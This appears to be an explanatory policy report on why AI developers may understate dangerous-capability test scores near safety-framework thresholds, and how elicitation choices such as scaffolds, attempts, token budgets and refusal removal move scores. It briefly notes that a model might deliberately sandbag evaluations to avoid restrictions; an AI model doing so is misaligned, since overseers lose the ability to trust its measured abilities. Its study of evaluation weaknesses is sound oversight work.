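# Incentives to stay below score thresholds that carry costly obligations

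## What is a capability threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra safeguards, restrictions or reporting for an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The ability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or speeding up AI research. A developer can release a model below the threshold with ordinary precautions, but must meet requirements that take money and time if the model is above it, such as tighter security, closer monitoring or a later release.

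The companies that build the most advanced models wrote most of the existing thresholds themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first set in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. The names of these documents vary, but each is a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets its capability thresholds and says what it will do when a model reaches one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The Californian and European rules require large developers to document how they assess severe risks, but leave each developer largely free to decide where to set its thresholds.

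The developer usually runs the tests as well, so it produces the evidence that determines whether the obligations apply. Because its costs jump at the threshold, it has a reason to prefer a low result. A finding that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out, and it relieves the developer of that threshold's obligations. Understatement is any choice, deliberate or not, that makes a reported score lower than careful testing would give. It can happen without lying, because testing a model involves a long series of decisions, many of which have no single correct answer.

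### How developers state their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. An ability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model with tools is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can "devise and execute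 end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

That definition includes no test score, so whoever applies it has to decide how many systems are "many", how well defended a system must be to count as hardened, and whether an engineer who restarts a stalled run has intervened.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the work of the people who rely on them. The fourth, for automated research, comes closest to being numerical. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI abilities were advancing at twice the expected rate and automation was a plausible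 cause. The second test depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the term "critical capability levels" for the points at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of human control. Google DeepMind describes these levels in words too, and pairs them with "early warning" tests. The alert points on those tests are set below the levels so that staff have time to prepare.

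### From model to obligation

The first decision is which version of the model to test. Training produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, which can differ in ability. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and to large changes in access, such as letting customers train an existing model further. It selects a checkpoint for earlier testing if its forecasts indicate a severe risk during development. Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one) are covered only if their abilities rise significantly and unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, decides doubtful cases.

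Testers cannot have people build a weapon to see whether a model helps them, so they use substitute tasks. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI's staff develop or adopt the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group approves the underlying threat model, which describes how the harm would occur. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic dropped that approach in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often, and now says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. That is reasonable in a changing field, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed test for checking the result.

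Testers then have to get the model to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. They can write good prompts, allow repeated attempts, train the model further and build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. OpenAI's standard is that its tests should approximate everything a determined adversary could extract. This means using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request on safety grounds. OpenAI's staff judge when they have done enough. The company treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, since users may later find better methods. If the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test, OpenAI plans to look for a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound.

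Developers can fall short of such standards unintentionally. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought the risk of substantial error was low. Its original policy also set numerical requirements, including a fixed share of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer.

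After elicitation, OpenAI compares the model's scores on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, explains that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has, so a high score tends to prolong the inquiry. If the model stays below the indicative threshold on every automated test, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action.

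Experts decide whether the scores show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, which may include attempts by human specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also set the model to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the company based its conclusion on all of this evidence.

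The people who make the final decision work for the developer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without its advice, but a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, determine whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal review bodies.

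These judgments have become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research as then defined, but added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI says it has, as a precaution, treated some models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they did but could not rule it out.

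The public learns the outcome mainly from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and threshold decisions. The developer writes the card and decides what to redact. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so the company also decides which results count towards the decision. Anthropic also publishes system cards, as well as a broader Risk Report every three to six months on its models and its reasoning about them. Under the Californian and European rules, OpenAI documents its assessments in another report on each model they cover.

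### The duties that follow

OpenAI's duties increase with the capability level. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires stronger security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own unwanted actions before large-scale use inside the company. The security measures include encryption, strict limits on staff access and independent audits, partly to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

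Restricting access to a model is another duty that can hurt a developer commercially. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and warned other users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release. Monitoring takes computing power that could otherwise go to research or customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this overhead is roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Some of these burdens begin before a developer reaches a final finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By then, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical, OpenAI had begun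 to pause internal activities that did not meet its stricter security rules.

Some crossings have less definite consequences. Google DeepMind links its levels to recommended degrees of security and, before outside release, to a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. GovAI recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet those recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

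### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Social scientists have long known that a measurement can lose its value once something important depends on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described this problem in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper on Britain's attempts to control its money supply. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

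Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, made a related argument in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he argued, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the figures, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track. This claim is broader than Goodhart's concern that a statistical relationship would break down, since it covers damage to the activity itself as well as to the figures.

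Writers usually illustrate both laws with scores that are too high. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the examples of schools that teach to the test, programmers who write needlessly long code because their employer counts lines, and managers who chase short-term sales for a bonus. Capability thresholds instead reward low scores. Campbell gave an example of this kind too, an American campaign against crime in which police forces recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories.

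The direction of the incentive matters because a low score is much harder to interpret than a high one. Barring leaked answers or a faulty test, a model that completes a task has shown that it can do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools, too few attempts or a careless prompt, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. A developer generally has to take some action to inflate a score, such as training on the test questions, but may only have to stop trying early to lower one.

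## Why would a developer want a lower score?

A developer whose model would cross a threshold under careful testing can either declare the crossing and take on the duties, or understate the model's ability and avoid them. Economists would treat this choice as a comparison of the costs of each option.

Declaring brings the cost of crossing, C, which includes extra security, monitoring and the sales a company loses when it delays a release or restricts access. It may also bring a benefit, B, if a powerful model impresses customers or investors. Understating costs c, the expense of lowering the score, and carries a chance p of detection, in which case the developer suffers a penalty F. The penalty covers fines and lost trust, as well as any duties that the developer then has to meet after all. A developer that weighs only these costs will understate when

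C − B > c + pF

Suppose C = 100, c = 2, F = 500 and B = 0, in any currency. Understating then costs 2 + 500p on average, which is less than the 100 that declaring costs if p is below 19.6%. A penalty five times the cost of crossing fails to deter a developer that expects to get caught less than about one time in five. At p = 10%, for example, understating costs 52. If being seen to cross is worth 60 (B = 60), declaring costs only 40 and is the better choice at p = 10%. The developer would still understate if it thought the chance of detection was below 7.6%.

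These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them. But C can be very large. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes a "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessments. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements expected at the next thresholds in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so much that the effect would be similar. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's justifications for the new policy was that the old one gave the company an incentive not to declare that its models had reached the higher thresholds.

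But F can be close to zero if the understatement breaks no rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws that rely on imperfect proxies, gives an example from arms control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, which did not violate the treaty. Similarly, if a developer chooses a weak but defensible test, even an outsider who notices the choice may have no violation to report.

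### Notches and bunching

In economics, a notch is a point where a small rise in a measured quantity causes a sudden jump in cost. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes many notches in tax systems, where a small change in behaviour can abruptly change what a person or firm owes. A capability threshold is also a notch, because a slightly higher score can trigger all of C at once.

The best-known evidence on how people respond to such thresholds comes from Pakistan. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return there between 2006 and 2008. At the time, a higher tax rate in Pakistan applied to a person's entire income, not only to the income above the cutoff as in most countries. If the rate rose from 5% to 7.5% above 100,000 rupees, someone who earned exactly 100,000 would keep 95,000, while someone who earned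 102,000 would keep only 94,350 and would be better off earning 100,000.

This gives people a reason to stay just below the cutoff, and the resulting excess of people there is called bunching. To measure it, Kleven and Waseem fitted a smooth curve to the number of people at incomes further from each cutoff, then used it to estimate how many would have been near the cutoff without the notch. They also had to allow for people's habit of reporting round numbers, because the cutoffs were round numbers. They found large, sharp bunching among the self-employed and a smaller amount among wage earners. In 2008, a reform let wage earners choose a schedule without the jumps, in which only the rate on additional income changed. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new cutoffs produced little or none.

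In the income ranges where earning less would have left people better off, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed did not respond to the notches. The version published the following year, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), also reports that most taxpayers in these ranges did not respond. Kleven and Waseem linked this partly to inexperience and inattention, which are less likely in a company that employs people to monitor its thresholds.

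Bunching can reflect real changes in behavior as well as false reporting. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. A developer can also stay below a threshold by making a less dangerous model, for instance by leaving certain biology papers out of the training data, which is what those who set the threshold would want. A cluster of models just under a threshold would therefore not prove that developers had understated their scores. There are also too few frontier models, and too few thresholds with a numerical scale, to use Kleven and Waseem's method on them. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, notes that researchers have begun to apply the method outside taxation, including to firms, as a later section of this report describes.

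### Why a low score proves little

In AI testing, the cost of lowering a score, c, is usually small and may even be negative, since allowing fewer attempts or keeping last year's scaffold saves money. Inflating a score takes more work. Mahran (2026) formalizes this asymmetry for the models themselves in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, showing that a system can hide its ability to tell two inputs apart but can't fake that ability if it lacks it.

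A failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, and thorough testing only partly solves this problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests cannot establish an upper bound on ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. A model that can do some steps of a dangerous task might learn the missing ones from material in its prompt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability.

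When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, how strongly this suggests that it lacks the ability depends on how much effort evaluators put into the test. Suppose evaluators think beforehand that the model has a 50% chance of having the ability, and assume that a model without it never passes. If their tests would expose the ability 95% of the time when it is there, a failure reduces the probability to about 5%. If the tests would expose it only half the time, a failure reduces the probability to about 33%. The reported score is the same in both cases, and nobody knows the true detection rate for a new model.

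Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. If the worry is that criminals will use a model, evaluators have to be better than the criminals at finding dangerous uses, but they don't have to find the model's full potential. They may have advantages, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further. Such work could justify a rule-out, provided that attackers can't steal the model and do the same. But a developer that limits its testing gives up much of this advantage.

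### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can stop tracking the goal behind it. They imagine a regulator that cannot observe its goal directly and selects cases by a measurable proxy. For a capability threshold, the goal is to identify dangerous models and the proxy is a test score.

The regressional form comes from random error. If a score equals true ability plus noise, then selecting on the score also selects on the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator accepts high values, but a threshold exempts low ones, so the exempt models will include some that scored below their true ability by chance. This affects honest developers too, and it gets worse if a developer tests several checkpoints and relies on the lowest result.

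In the extremal form, the proxy works in the range where people first studied it and fails outside it. A biology quiz might distinguish fairly well between weak models but reveal little about a model that can plan and correct laboratory work. Again, nobody has to cheat, although a developer may be slow to replace a test that keeps producing convenient results.

The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades without the pupils learning any more. Similarly, training a model to refuse dangerous questions can lower its score on a capability test, but someone who gets past the refusals may still be able to extract the knowledge.

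Finally, the adversarial form involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one version to Campbell's law. They call another the cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In the second version, the regulator creates the problem by attaching a reward to the proxy. The other party then finds and changes some cause of the proxy that the regulator had assumed was constant.

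Capability thresholds fit the cobra effect best. A test score depends on both the model's ability and the testers' effort, and a threshold makes sense only if that effort is consistently high. When a high score triggers costly obligations, the developer has a reason to put less effort into testing. Under a company's own policy, the developer also chooses the measure that constrains it, so it can respond to the incentive by rewriting the test as well as by doing badly on it.

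*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this classification, argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error is not really what Goodhart had in mind. The first objection matters here because the category could cover anything from fraud to a careless prompt.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising for a measure depends on how often the measure misses the goal by a wide margin. If extreme misses are common enough, optimising hard for the measure can be harmful, not just useless. With thresholds, this would mean that a strong preference for low scores favours the models whose dangers the tests underestimate most.

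### Where to set the pass mark

A regulator that expects developers to manipulate their results can allow for this when it sets the pass mark. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, found that the regulator should generally set a stricter pass mark than it really needs. Their leading example is car emissions tests. In their model, the tested party always wants approval and can secretly alter what the test measures, at a cost that grows with the size of the alteration. This cost can include expected fines and reputational damage, so it corresponds to c + pF above.

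Suppose models are given a danger score from 0 to 100, and those above 50 are truly dangerous. Avoiding the duties is worth 40 to a developer, and each point of understatement costs 4, so the developer is willing to take up to 10 points off. If the pass mark is 50, a model with a true score of 58 will pass. If the regulator lowers the mark to 40, the developer would have to take 18 points off that model's score at a cost of 72, which isn't worth it. The developer of a safe model at 45 has to take off only 5 points, at a cost of 20, so it falsifies the result and the model passes. The lower mark therefore subjects dangerous models to the duties and exempts safe ones, as the regulator wanted, even though some developers of safe models cheat.

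This only works if understating the score is costly enough. If each point costs 0.5, the developer is willing to take off as many as 80 points, and no pass mark on the scale will stop it. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when costs are intermediate, the best test uses the strictest possible mark and also approves some non-compliant cases at random, because a party that might pass honestly has less to gain from falsifying. When costs are low, the test must sometimes reject compliant cases as well. If falsifying costs nothing, the test conveys no useful information, and the only remedy is a way to detect the falsification.

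It may be worryingly easy for AI developers to understate their scores. They can stop a test early at no expense, so the main deterrent to a large understatement is the risk that someone notices. This suggests that a stricter pass mark won't achieve much unless outsiders can also check how the developer ran the test.

Developers have used stricter thresholds, such as Anthropic's original safety buffer, but for other reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers can't test constantly, and a model may improve between tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative margins because unknown prompting techniques might reveal more ability. A developer that understates its scores uses up the margin meant to cover these uncertainties. A stricter threshold also penalises honest developers.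 In the example above, a developer that honestly reported its safe model's score of 45 would have to take on duties that less honest competitors avoided.

### Sandbagging, motivated judgment and under-investment

A developer can also understate its model's score without choosing to hide what it knows the model can do. Suppose three developers each report a score of 45 for the same model, which would score 60 under careful testing, and the duties apply from 50.

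At one company, a manager tells the testers to go back to an old scaffold because the new one pushes the score over 50. This is deliberate sandbagging by the developer. (Models may also sandbag on their own account. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists as a risk that a model might underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions, in which case even an honest developer would report too low a score.)

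At another company, nobody intends to mislead anyone. The testers get a score of 45, find it plausible and stop. If they had got 55, they would have checked for leaked answers and faulty grading, and perhaps rerun the test. These checks are sensible, but the testers make them only when the result is unwelcome. This is motivated judgment, and it can happen without managers telling anyone to do it. Karnofsky worries about a related tendency, that people who find a safety requirement unreasonable will try to meet its letter rather than its spirit.

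The last company gave two people a week to do the job. They would have reported 45 even if nothing had depended on the score, so this is plain under-investment. Outsiders can't easily judge how common this is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework listed suitable elicitation methods, including further training and the use of tools, but gave no evidence that they would match the efforts of likely attackers. This is a gap in the company's justification, but it doesn't show that its tests were poor.

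A reader of the three reports could not tell the companies apart, but each company would respond to a different remedy. A larger penalty might deter the manager, but it would have less effect on testers who sincerely believe their result, since they don't think they have anything to hide. The understaffed team needs time and money, or a rule requiring a minimum amount of testing. Internal records could help distinguish the cases by showing which results the testers rechecked, or how much effort went into dangerous-capability tests compared with the benchmarks the company advertises.

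Companies can also under-invest in testing to avoid a higher score. A company that expects a higher score to cost it 100 has little reason to pay for a better test. The incentive may have its main effect when managers set the testing budget, months before anyone sees a score.

### What pulls the other way

The same calculation can favour a higher score. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold advertises the model, and some dangerous abilities have obvious buyers. A model that can find flaws in well-defended software can also help the software's owners fix them. Far fewer customers want help with pathogens, so B is probably larger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, and the incentive to understate cybersecurity scores is probably weaker.

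Companies can also advertise a model through its scores on ordinary coding and science benchmarks without declaring that it has crossed a threshold. But publishing those scores makes an understated hacking score harder to hide, because people will ask why a model that leads the field in programming is so poor at hacking.

Liability could make a developer either more or less willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. If a developer rules out a dangerous ability and the model later helps someone cause harm, the victims' lawyers can question how thoroughly the developer tested for it. The prospect of a large claim raises F well above any regulatory fine. But declaring a crossing creates a record that the developer knew about the danger, so a cautious legal department might prefer that the developer never found out.

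A deliberate understatement is more likely to be detected because it usually requires several staff to cooperate or keep quiet. GovAI notes that Anthropic gives employees an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy, shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance, and has a third party check every year whether it followed its main procedures. These arrangements are better suited to exposing an order to cheat than a shared habit of stopping early, which may not seem like a violation to anyone.

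Karnofsky, who helped to develop the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023, recalls that it relied on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had publicly endorsed, rather than on ironclad commitments. GovAI similarly argues that Anthropic's old promise to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate protections. Yet a company can avoid that embarrassment either by building the protections or by concluding that its model doesn't need them yet. Concern for reputation gives companies a reason to score their models honestly only if outsiders have a realistic chance of spotting a score that is too low.

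## How far can testing effort alone move a score?

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks, report honestly and still get scores on opposite sides of a threshold, because one worked harder at drawing out what the model can do (elicitation). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. Some methods take almost no effort, while others take weeks of skilled work.

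### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Improving a prompt takes only staff time, but a poor prompt can make a capable model look incapable. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, a scaffold designed for working with a human user. The model sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggests that prompts urging the models not to give up early might improve their results moderately. METR also had to rescore some correct answers that its software had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

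Tools and scaffolds take more work, because engineers have to build and debug them, but they can raise scores a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with a custom setup.

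Anthropic found a similar gap when it tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up kernels, the low-level routines that carry out an AI system's calculations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model's best speed-up was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours for a 300-fold one, so the model appeared to do roughly a day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a working week with the experimental one.

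The formal threshold for this test was only 100-fold, so the model exceeded it with either scaffold. Had the threshold been 300-fold, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether the model exceeded it. Anthropic interpreted the gap between scaffolds as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance. It ruled out automated research capability mainly on the basis of a staff survey, and called that conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

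But better-known scaffolds do not always help. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. Neither product produced significantly longer time horizons. When METR resampled its data to allow for chance, Claude Code beat one of METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat another in 14.5%.

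These findings are compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing a bad scaffold with a decent one, or from tailoring a scaffold to a particular task. A developer that already has a good scaffold may struggle to raise its score much further, but it can easily lower its score by using a worse scaffold.

### The number of attempts

Another attempt requires only more computing power. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of single attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 89%. With three attempts, that chance of success is 49%, and with four it is 59%. If the threshold is 50%, the model stays below it when testers allow three attempts and crosses it when they allow four.

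Extra attempts help less if the model keeps making the same mistake. A model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others will score 20% however often it tries. Extra attempts also add little when a model already scores close to the maximum. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of single attempts and, with 30 tries at each challenge, solved every one Anthropic ran.

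Near a threshold, the way testers combine repeated attempts can decide the result. Anthropic reports the best score on most of its tests of automated research, which it generally runs 30 times. In one of them, a forecasting task of medium difficulty, Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline in only one run, which a shorter series of tests could easily have missed. But for a set of 45 hard software problems, Anthropic averages ten trials. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 problems on average, just below the threshold of 22.5. If Anthropic had counted every problem the model solved at least once, the model would probably have passed, since it would have needed only 23. The result didn't affect which protections applied, because Anthropic had already adopted those linked to that threshold.

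The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. Criminals looking for a flaw in a program they can run on their own computers can see whether an attack works and easily try again, so a test should allow many attempts. If they are attacking a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate on the first attempt is more relevant. That rate is also more relevant for a novice who wants to grow a pathogen, since he may be unable to tell a good protocol from a bad one and could lose weeks on each failure. An expert could discard the worst suggestions before starting, so allowing several attempts would better measure how much the model could help him. Anthropic similarly says that, for network attacks, a model that succeeds only after many attempts may not help novices who need it to do everything but could help experts.

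Counting the best of several answers assumes that the user can tell which one is best. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models that could keep submitting answers but got no feedback. Scoring only the first or last answer, instead of the best, lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

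### How long the model can work

Models write their reasoning and commands in tokens, short pieces of text that are often smaller than a word. Testers usually limit the number of tokens in each attempt to save money. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical hacking tests allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold.

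AISI's success rates rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the token budget. This makes the last few points expensive, since going from 25 million tokens to 50 million adds only about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. But a run with a limit of 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,550, a trivial sum for a company that may have to delay a major release if its model crosses the threshold.

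AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimated how the token budget affects time horizons. When the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of hacking task that the most advanced models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a capability threshold.

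Larger budgets help much less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using budgets well above the usual ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
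| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3* |

*\*HealthBench uses its own point scale.*

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. On the two software benchmarks, AISI found that performance was about 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. METR also found that raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

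AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't. A tight token limit may therefore understate a model's hacking ability more than the quality of its advice on biology, which is harder to check without a laboratory.

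In trials with human participants, testers also choose how long people can work with the model. Anthropic asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52 on average, while those in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 0.61. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences between its trials. Extra days also cost far more than extra tokens, because participants with doctorates have to be paid for their time.

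Testers can have good reasons for setting a low token limit. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold to track time horizons, and stated that both artificially lower success rates. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that researchers who build benchmarks often can't afford long runs. A small budget is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but readers need to know what it was.

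### Removing refusals and training the model further

Most released models refuse some dangerous requests. If testers count refusals as failures, the score mixes ability with willingness. A model that could answer 60% of a set of questions but refuses a third of them at random will score 40%. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse. This takes little extra work for a developer that already has such a version, but outside testers need the developer to provide it. Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6 and saw no sign that refusals had reduced its scores on hacking tasks.

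A helpful-only model may still hold back on harmful tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that aversion to these tasks can survive unless developers include some dangerous ones in the helpful-only training.

Testers can go further and train the model on tasks similar to those in the test. This takes suitable examples, computing power and specialists, so it usually costs more than changing a prompt or allowing more attempts. Testers split the tasks into two groups, train the model on one and test it on the other. If the score rises sharply after a little training, the model probably had much of the ability already. If the rise takes a lot of training, it is harder to tell whether the testers revealed an ability or created it. The developer might then object that the score is for a model it never intended to release, although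 anyone who stole the model could train it the same way.

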